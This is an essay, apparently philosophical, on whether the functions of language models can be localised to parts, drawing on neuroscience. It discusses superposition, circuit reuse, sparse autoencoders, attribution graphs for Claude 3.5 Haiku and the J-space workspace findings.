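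Factual recall is a similar case. Asking where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris assumes that the fact is one item, but changing what the model says about the tower doesn't change what it says about Paris's landmarks. When the model is asked which country the tower is in, some of the support for "France" also comes from attention heads that promote countries for any subject, and it would be strange to say that those heads store a fact about the Eiffel Tower. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), which examines another editing method, describes the storage of facts as "distributed but partially localizable".

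Asking where an operation happens is still useful. Early MLP layers do most of the subject enrichment, and later attention heads do much of the extraction. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) found traces of factual localization, though weaker ones, even when the model received speech instead of text. But someone who wants to delete a dangerous fact needs to know what change to the weights would stop the model from producing it under any prompt, and Hase and colleagues' results show that tracing doesn't answer this.

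Researchers can also redescribe a phenomenon to avoid admitting failure, so the new description should explain something that the old one didn't. This one may help explain the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. If a model stored the fact as one item, it should be able to recall it from either A or B. But if it looks up attributes from a subject, training on "A is B" would strengthen only the lookup from A. Chughtai and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation and call their evidence indirect.

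## Polysemantic neurons, neural reuse and degeneracy

Nanda and colleagues found no recognizable steps inside the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport. A general obstacle to such searches is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In large language models, neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Many attention heads are polysemantic too, and most brain areas take part in a wide range of tasks. One part might do many things for several reasons, and whether it has a function of its own depends on the reason.

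### Three features in two neurons

A neuron can be polysemantic just because the features don't line up with the neurons. In the earlier example of a model that classifies an animal and its color, one neuron held the sum of the two signals and another held the difference, so both neurons responded to both features. That network still had as many neurons as features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks also represent more features than they have neurons, by giving the features directions that are not quite at right angles to one another. (Van Gelder used "superposition" more broadly, for any case in which items share units or weights.)

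Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features of a text: whether it contains a recipe, a DNA sequence or a legal citation. Each feature gets a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

- recipe: (1, 0)
- DNA: (−0.5, 0.87)
- citation: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the neurons' values by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. If the text contains only a recipe, the neurons hold (1, 0). The reading for "recipe" is then 1, but the reading for "DNA" is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5 instead of 0. This error is called interference.

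| Text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recipe reading | DNA reading | Citation reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| DNA | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Citation | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Recipe and DNA | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This removes all the interference in the first three rows. When two features are present, the network still identifies the right ones, but at half strength, and when all three are present, it detects none of them.

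Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features coincide. If each one appears independently in 1% of texts, the average squared error, summed over the three readings, is about 0.00015. If the network gave recipes and DNA a neuron each and ignored citations, the error would be 0.01, about 66 times as large. But if each feature appeared in half of all texts, superposition would do slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.5. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning absent most of the time.

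Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to squeeze artificial features through a narrower layer and recover them on the other side:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, W contains one direction for each feature, and b is a list of constants that can cancel small amounts of interference. The example above uses the same formula with b set to zero. In one experiment, a network had to fit five features of different importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five as the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never kept more features than they had dimensions.

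Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, since they can't interfere with each other in any actual input. This may be why polysemantic neurons often respond to largely unrelated things. If recipes and DNA sequences almost never appear in the same text, having them share a neuron will rarely cause interference.

A network can represent many features this way, but only a limited number can be active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies the same formula with features that are either on or off. It proves that, with well-chosen directions, the network can always recover which features are on if their number stays below a limit that grows with the square root of the number of neurons. If the active features are random, the limit is much higher and grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons.

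Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Their main experiments concern storing features and reading them back, though they also trained small networks to compute absolute values in superposition.

Superposition makes it difficult to ablate one feature without affecting others. If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, the network no longer detects recipes, and its readings for DNA and citations fall from 1 to 0.75. Removing the recipe direction instead has the same effect, because in this example that direction is neuron 1. In the animal and color example, a researcher could delete one signal and leave the other intact because the two directions were at right angles.

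### Cells that respond to combinations

Some brain cells respond to several variables for a different reason. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that it is important for complex tasks. Suppose a monkey has to look left for a red light and right for a green one, but a tone reverses the rule. No weighted sum of a signal for the color and a signal for the tone gives the right answer in all four cases. The network that Ramsey and colleagues trained on propositions about animals had the same problem. One solution is to have a cell that responds only to red without the tone and another that responds only to green with it. The monkey should look left if either is active.

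Polysemantic neurons in artificial networks and such cells have almost opposite requirements. Mixed selectivity is useful because the color and the tone occur together, while superposition works because the features rarely do. A researcher can therefore try to tell them apart by presenting two features at once. In the table, neuron 1 holds 1 for a recipe, −0.5 for DNA and 0.5 for both, the sum of its separate responses. A cell that detects a combination responds to the two features together in a way that its responses to each alone don't predict. The test is less clear for a real MLP neuron, which applies a nonlinear function to its input, so its responses may not add up even when its features are unrelated.

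A cell can also respond to several things because they are associated with each other. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which responded to pictures of the actress and of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A list of what activates a cell isn't enough to show which of these explanations is right.

### Neural reuse

On a larger scale, Anderson (2010) argues in *Neural reuse* that brains commonly put circuits established for one purpose to other uses, often without losing the original function. Rathkopf quotes an example from Roberto Cabeza and Lars Nyberg's review of 275 brain-imaging studies. Studies of attention, space perception, imagery and three kinds of memory all found activity in parietal area 7, toward the back of the brain. Attention researchers usually attributed this activity to attention, memory researchers to memory, and so on. According to *Behavioural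 profiling of autism connectivity abnormalities*, Anderson and colleagues later measured how widely each region's activity was spread over different kinds of task, and found some diversity in most regions.

Neural reuse can happen within days as well as over evolutionary time. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* describes an experiment in which sighted people wore blindfolds and practiced reading braille intensively for five days. Afterwards, their visual cortex was causally involved in touch.

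The best parallel in a transformer comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, to compare indirect object identification with a task in which the text lists three colored objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks for the color of one of them. They traced a circuit for each task and compared the most important heads. Of 32 heads, 25 (78%) were in both circuits.

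Their roles were also much the same, since both tasks use the heads that detect repeated words and the mover heads that copy the answer. The main difference is in the middle of the circuit, where the inhibition heads don't help with colors because they spread their signal over all the colors. Instead, three "content gatherer" heads direct the mover heads to the object the question is about.

Merullo and colleagues used this difference to test whether the parts work the same way in both tasks. The model answered only 49.6% of the color questions correctly. Based on the account of the names circuit, they forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colors. This is strong evidence of reuse,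 because they used a description from one task to correctly predict what the same heads would do in another. It is not a way to improve the model, since the experimenters had to know the wrong answers in advance.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, found something similar for ten operations that edit strings of symbols. Circuits for similar operations overlapped, and combining circuits produced more complex operations. Reuse isn't universal, though. Merullo and colleagues report essentially no overlap in GPT-2 small between the indirect object circuit and a circuit for comparing numbers that other researchers found. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers shouldn't assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

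Anderson also describes circuits that had one use first and acquired others later, which mostly doesn't apply to transformers. A language model trains on names and colors at the same time, so there is usually no reason to call one use the original. The heads in Pythia that began with high induction scores and later became function-vector heads may be an exception.

### Overlap without a shared operation

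In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) show that two tasks can share components without sharing a procedure. They compared circuits in five models for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and multiple-choice science questions. They first treated each attention head and each whole MLP layer as one component. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

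In Llama-3.2-3B, most of the overlap came from MLP layers. All six circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of these heads sent most of its attention to the start of the text, whatever the task. We learn little about addition or science questions from knowing that both need these components, just as we learn little about reading or swimming from knowing that both need oxygen.

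Li and Subramani then repeated the experiment with single neurons, and the differences rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. Neuron-level circuits are far more specific to their tasks, but they vary widely from one example to the next. With the first method, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 3.9% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6% for the larger components. The larger components are therefore too coarse to distinguish the tasks, and the neurons vary too much to describe how the model does a task in general.

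Brain researchers face the same ambiguity. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* found regions that were active in two different tasks, but the detailed pattern of activity within each region differed somewhat between tasks. The paper suggests that such regions are mosaics of smaller populations, each preferring certain tasks. Single neurons can also take part in several tasks. *Adaptive coding in the human brain* cites monkey recordings in which 24% of prefrontal neurons did so, and an instance in which 44% did.

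A component that two tasks share may therefore perform one operation in both, contain separate parts that happen to lie close together, or represent unrelated features in superposition. The comparison between neural reuse and superposition fails here, because in a clear case of reuse the part performs the same operation in each task, as the mover heads do when they copy, while recipes and DNA sequences share a neuron without any common operation. Counting shared parts can't distinguish these possibilities, and the count depends on the method used to find the circuits. Li and Subramani's two methods agreed so poorly that their circuits for the same task overlapped less than one method's circuits for different tasks.

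### Degeneracy

Degeneracy is roughly the reverse of reuse, in that different structures perform the same function. The genetic code is the standard example, because several triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology. In 2002, Cathy Price and Karl Friston discussed what it means for studies of brain damage, where a patient who loses one of two systems that can each perform a task may show no deficit.

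Degeneracy differs from strict redundancy, in which the spare part is a copy of the original. By this standard, the backup heads in GPT-2 small show a mixture of degeneracy and redundancy.

Degeneracy can also exist across individuals, when two brains or two networks do the same thing by different means. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found this in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour dial, so 9 + 5 = 2. The networks represented numbers as points on circles, but small changes in their design or starting weights led to two different procedures.

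In the "clock" procedure, the network adds the two angles. It can do this by multiplying coordinates, since

cos(α + β) = cos α × cos β − sin α × sin β.

In the "pizza" procedure, the network averages the two points and uses the position of their midpoint. For 9 + 5, the midpoint is halfway from the center of the dial to 7. For 1 + 1, it is at 1, directly opposite 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can determine the answer from which line the midpoint is on. This fails for pairs like 4 and 10, whose midpoint is the center of the dial, where all the lines cross, so the network needs further information for them.

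Both procedures divide the task into recognizable steps, so either could support a complex localization, but the steps differ. A researcher who worked out one network and assumed the others were like it could be wrong about all the others. The same caution applies to the six versions of GPT-2 small that He and colleagues compared. Bechtel and Richardson's categories therefore apply to individual trained networks, and two networks with the same behavior could belong in different categories.

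### One abstract function or many functions in context

Philosophers have proposed two ways of describing a part that is involved in many tasks. One is to look for a single operation that it performs in all of them. Rathkopf does this by describing a brain area as transforming a signal in a certain manner. He gives the example of a theory that calls the hippocampus an "associator of last resort", meaning that it links patterns too dissimilar for other areas to connect. This description covers many kinds of task without mentioning any of them, and unlike "predicts sequences", it isn't true of the whole brain.

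In *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function*, Burnston (2016) argues against the assumption that every area has one such computation. His example is area MT in the visual cortex, which is best known for responding to motion. Researchers noticed early on that depth also affected MT's cells, but treated this as unrelated to depth perception until later experiments showed that MT contributes to it. According to Burnston, attempts to model MT have produced many models of different aspects of what it does, but no single computation. The most general models don't by themselves explain or predict what MT does in a particular context. He concludes that a description of an area's function has to include the context. He also points out that Rathkopf criticized other theories for being too abstract without considering whether the objection applied to his own.

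Evidence from transformers partly supports both philosophers. A single description, copy suppression, explained several behaviors of head 10.7. Luger and colleagues, however, had the exact weights of the line-width head but found the limits of its behavior with years only by testing different years. The better approach probably varies from part to part.

If one abstract operation covers everything a part does, the part can belong to many complex localizations at once, as Merullo and colleagues' mover heads do. A researcher who named these heads after one task would be wrong only about the name.

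If a part's function depends on context, its category depends on whether that context is the input or the activity of other parts. An attention head that does one thing in computer code and another in poetry can still belong to a complex localization in each. A function that depends on the activity of other parts is a sign of integration. *Allocating structure to function* cites an early example from Friston, in which whether a region of the temporal lobe responded selectively to faces depended on how active part of the parietal cortex was. The distinction is less sharp in a transformer, because the text determines the activity of every part, so a dependence on other parts can always be restated as a dependence on the text. The distinction then depends on whether the restated description is still short enough to be useful.

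Neither approach works well for a neuron that represents features in superposition. A more abstract description would be empty, because recipes, DNA and legal citations have no operation in common. A list of contexts is little better, because if neuron 1 holds −0.5, the text could contain DNA or a citation, and we need neuron 2's value to tell which. Even this tiny network looks like an integrated system when its parts are neurons, because the meaning of one neuron's value depends on the value of another. If its parts are features, it looks like a complex localization, because the reading along the DNA direction is positive only if the text contains DNA, whatever the other two readings are. This is a good reason to look for the feature directions in a real model, as researchers do when they build feature dictionaries.

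## Sparse features and attribution graphs

If a model represents more features than it has neurons, researchers won't find the features by looking at neurons one at a time. Many researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions and expresses each of the model's activations as a combination of a few of them. They can then treat the directions as the model's parts and draw attribution graphs of how those parts affect one another on a particular prompt.

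### Learning a dictionary of directions

The researcher records a large number of activation vectors from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. For each vector x, the autoencoder calculates how strongly every feature is present, then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

strengths: f = ReLU(Ex + b)

rebuilt vector: x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the features' directions. The autoencoder learns them, along with E, b and c, by minimizing

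loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

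The earlier example of recipes, DNA sequences and legal citations shows why the penalty helps. Two neurons represented these three features by directions 120 degrees apart. A dictionary with those three directions rebuilds any text about one topic perfectly, using one feature at strength 1. A dictionary with a positive and a negative direction for each neuron could also rebuild every text perfectly, but a DNA text, at (−0.5, 0.87), would need two features with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. Averaged over the three topics, the penalty is about 24% higher for the neuron-based dictionary, so training favors the dictionary with the three topic directions.

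Researchers now localize a concept to a direction, which usually spans many neurons that also help represent other things. To ablate the feature, they subtract its direction, multiplied by the feature's strength, and leave the rest of the activation vector unchanged.

### Whether a feature is a new direct localization

Saying that a feature represents legal citations assigns a whole concept to a single part, much as Gall assigned a whole faculty to one organ. But representing something isn't an operation, so the claim isn't yet a localization in Bechtel and Richardson's sense. It becomes one when researchers also specify what activates the feature and how later parts of the model use it.

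Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that experimenters can decode an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. A feature could likewise carry information that the model never uses.

The label can also be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Based on ordinary text, they thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5". When they ran all 10,000 addition problems, it responded to pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9, but not to other pairs whose sums end in 5, such as those ending in 7 and 8. This is Munk's mistake of assigning a part too broad a function. They could correct it only because they could test every case, which isn't possible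 for a feature that seems to represent refusals.

Two further problems come from the dictionary itself. In feature splitting, one concept turns into several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. None was, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. (They used a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder, which has the same problem.)

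In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty can cause this by itself. Suppose a model represents "American city" and "New York" by two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when the text is about New York. If the dictionary has exactly these directions, the penalty for such a text is 2. If the dictionary's second direction instead points halfway between them, one feature with a strength of 1.41 can reconstruct the whole vector. This lowers the loss, but the "American city" feature no longer activates for New York. A researcher who ablated that feature to stop the model from using information about American cities would therefore miss New York.

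In 2025 Leask and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes don't share one set of basic units, so a larger dictionary doesn't simply add what a smaller one missed. Hu and colleagues cite this work for the conclusion that features aren't a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They also cite a 2026 study in which Gerasimov and colleagues trained several autoencoders independently and found that individual features varied from one autoencoder to the next, but the subspaces that groups of features occupied were reproducible.

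A defender could answer that different dictionaries can all be accurate, just as maps of a country's provinces and of its districts can be. That seems right up to a point. If ablating a feature has the predicted effect, its direction affects the model's computation, whether or not another dictionary would have produced the same feature. But the phrase "the model's feature for X" is too strong. On this evidence, it is safer to assign a concept to a small group of related directions than to a single one.

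### From features to a graph

An autoencoder describes the state of a model at one layer without explaining how the model got from there to its next state. A transcoder comes closer to this. It learns to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from the layer's input, so its features stand in for a piece of the computation. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Its loss resembles the autoencoder's:

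loss = Σ ‖predicted MLP output − actual MLP output‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × size of output weights × activation)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over features. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is close to a count of active features.

A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. The best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded any that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

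A replacement model that differs from the original model half the time can't explain a particular answer. The researchers therefore built a separate version for each prompt, adding back whatever the transcoder had missed and holding the attention patterns and normalization at their values from the original run. This version gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the correction forces it to, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

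The attribution graph shows the influences inside this corrected model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs, and error nodes for the parts that the transcoder missed. An edge from one feature to another has the value

edge = activation of the first feature × weight between them.

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace them further back. A full graph may have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth, which reduced the behavior explained by about 20%, and then grouped similar features by hand.

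### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known graph comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have identified the state first.

The graph supports the second possibility. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote saying a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin". To illustrate how this last step might work with invented numbers, suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 3 and receives 2 from the Texas features, 1.5 from the capital features and 0.5 from an error node. The total of 4 activates it. Without the Texas features the total is 2, and without the capital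 features it is 2.5, so ablating either group switches the feature off.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the intermediate step by replacing the Texas features with California features in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". The later part of the computation seems to find the capital of whatever state it receives, since a memorized link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce this answer. Researchers can also change the operation itself. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, replacing the values for "antonym" with values for "synonym" made the model complete "the opposite of small is" with "little".

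For this prompt, the result is a complex localization. One group of features identifies the state, another specifies that the answer should be a capital, and a third combines them. Factual recall in one step can have a similar structure. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found one path from the name that promoted basketball and another from "plays" and "sport" that promoted sports in general. Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the features on the other path, much as Chughtai and colleagues' additive account would predict.

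### What the graphs leave out

According to Seven Mental's summary of the paper, attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts, so the published case studies show what the method can do when it works.

The largest omission from attribution graphs is how attention patterns form. A graph includes the information that attention heads carry from one position to another, but not why the heads attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to this answer, but it does not show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is central to how an induction head works. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but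 did not show how the model had selected 1945. Further investigation revealed three "correct answer" features that played a crucial role.

The intervention tests in *Circuit Tracing* can't reveal this omission, because Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed when they changed features, even if the change would normally have redirected an attention head. They suggest explaining attention through pairs of features, one at each of the two positions that attention links. With 235 active features at each position, there are about 55,000 feature pairs to consider for every pair of positions.

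Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation that matters. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. For instance, familiar names suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain why the model answers a question about a made-up person, a researcher needs to know why these features stayed off.

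The replacement model may also reach the right activations through different computations from those in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one built with a cross-layer transcoder and the other with an ordinary transcoder for each layer. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen activated one for Denmark, and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues regard short paths as an advantage because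 they are easier to read, but acknowledge that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the original model does have this mutual reinforcement. This matters for judging integration, because a method that shortens paths can make a system look more like a simple sequence than it is.

### From one prompt to many

The Dallas graph describes one prompt. Another question about a state capital might activate different features, and the attention patterns would differ too. The transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle they offer a description that always holds. But among millions of features, many large weights connect pairs that are never active together, so they look important but have no effect. Weighting each connection by how often its features are active together removes many of these, though it also discards cases in which one feature consistently suppresses another.

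Addition is the clearest success. To solve 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the approximate size of the sum on one path and its last digit on another. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, so the two paths seem to perform separate operations. Once the researchers considered only features active on two-digit addition, they could interpret most of the connections, and the same structure held across the 10,000 problems.

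They could also explain why the model needs an intermediate step. Suppose a single feature detected sums of 5 by adding a contribution from each number. It would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those two inputs equal the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems use the same four contributions. At least one of the second pair must therefore also have a positive input, and the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. So the model needs features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, before it can have a feature for the sum.

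There is less evidence outside arithmetic that a graph's structure extends across prompts. Anthropic released its graph-building software in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of its library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a later proposal for labeling graphs automatically, still lists stability across prompts as something to test. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts in a model with about 2 billion parameters, and it doesn't model how attention selects its targets either.

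A method that needs no feature dictionary provides better evidence for two-step reasoning in general. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across the 50 questions, replacing the representation of the middle step with that of a random alternative from the same category produced the appropriate new answer in 70% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

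Exchanging the middle step, the animal, took effect about 17% earlier, by depth in the network, than exchanging the answers themselves. This suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number, and that the exchange did not work just because the representation of "ant" already included some of the answer "6". These results make it likely that the model handles many two-step questions in the same broad way, even if the particular features and connections vary.

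### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues found these representations with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. Combining the average with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A vector that points along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The J-space consists of combinations of a few such directions.

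Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, many specialized brain processes work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared medium that makes it available to all of them. They claim only that the J-space has some of the same functions, and take no position on whether the model has experiences. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, note that Anthropic revised its report before publication, partly in response to their queries.

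The main evidence for a shared medium comes from experiments in which several processes use the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each one correctly for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double the strength. It was most reliable for countries and worked poorly for numbers, which the model may represent differently.

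The J-space is also small. A typical vector in the middle layers contains about 25 of these directions at above-chance levels, and they account for at most 10% of its variance. Anthropic says that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one only at the tokens of the question about it. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

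Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely changed scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. The ablation shows that multi-step reasoning depends on the J-space, but it doesn't localize the reasoning there, because the steps themselves could take place in the attention heads and MLP layers that read from the J-space and write to it. Similarly, cutting the telephone lines between a company's offices would stop joint projects but not local work, even though the people in the offices do the projects.

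A widely shared medium is not by itself evidence of integration, even though any part that writes to it can affect every part that reads from it. Everything in a house can draw on the same electricity supply, and an electrician can still understand the toaster without studying the refrigerator. A common format can even help keep parts separate, since each part has to deal only with the format and not with the workings of the others. The enzymes of fermentation share ATP and NAD, but the pathway is integrated because its early reactions need what the later ones supply.

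The country experiments point towards complex localization. "France" seems to identify the country in question, and a researcher can describe this role without mentioning which part of the model will use it. If the rest of the model consisted of separate modules that communicated only through a channel this narrow, it would come close to Simon's nearly decomposable systems. However, Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of such modules, and the model's use of Spanish shows that information also travels outside the channel.

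Integration is more plausible in how the contents of the J-space compete. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were detectable at once, and older words dropped out as new ones arrived. After a list of eight animals, a single color displaced most of the animals. Whether "shark" is available to later parts of the model therefore depends on what else the model has just read. This doesn't show that the role of "shark" changes with the other concepts present. Gurnee and colleagues' method lists the concepts that are present but doesn't show how the model connects them, so it can't distinguish a shark that eats a seal from a seal that eats a shark. A researcher could test whether a concept's role depends on the others by making the same exchange while varying the rest of the J-space. If the effect changed in ways that no short description of the exchanged concept could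 predict, the J-space would be integrated in the stronger sense.

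## Whether interpretability research has followed the same sequence

Fermentation research went from one enzyme to a chain of reactions and then to an integrated pathway. Interpretability research can seem to have followed the same order, from single neurons to circuits and then to systems whose parts depend heavily on one another. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe part of this sequence in *Unboxing the Black Box*. They discuss narrow studies of individual neurons and write that researchers have moved over time to larger elements, such as attention heads and whole layers.

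The size of a part doesn't determine the kind of localization. A researcher who claims that one layer stores a fact makes a simple localization, even though a layer contains thousands of neurons. Someone who works out how a few neurons each contribute something different to recognizing a dog's head makes a complex one. To test whether research followed the sequence, we have to look at what researchers claimed about the parts, and when.

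### The sentiment neuron and the vision circuits

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processed the text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned only to predict the next byte. Recurrent networks are an older design than the transformer and carry a running state forward from one step to the next.

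Radford and colleagues then used the units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier with access to all 4,096 units was right 92.88% of the time, compared with 92.30% for a single unit with a cutoff. They concluded that this unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment. The model wrote positive reviews when they fixed the unit at 1 and negative reviews when they fixed it at −1, though some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences.

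This is a fairly well-supported direct localization. The accuracy figures show that one unit is nearly enough to classify a review's sentiment, but they don't show that the other units lack the information. Testing that would require training a classifier on the remaining 4,095 units. The result also explains as little about how the model computes sentiment as zymase explained about fermentation. In this kind of recurrent network, each unit's new value depends on the previous values of all the others, so the rest of the network helps compute the sentiment that this unit records.

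Three years later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) described several complex localizations in the image classifier InceptionV1. In one, a path of neurons through several layers detects left-facing dog heads, and a second path detects right-facing ones. The two paths inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. In another, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels.

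The dates fit so far, but in this part of the field's history, researchers moved from studying whole networks to studying smaller parts. Olah and colleagues wrote that most interpretability research tried to give simple explanations of a whole network's behavior. They proposed studying single neurons and weights instead, as biologists had done with cells.

### Single directions for refusal and character traits

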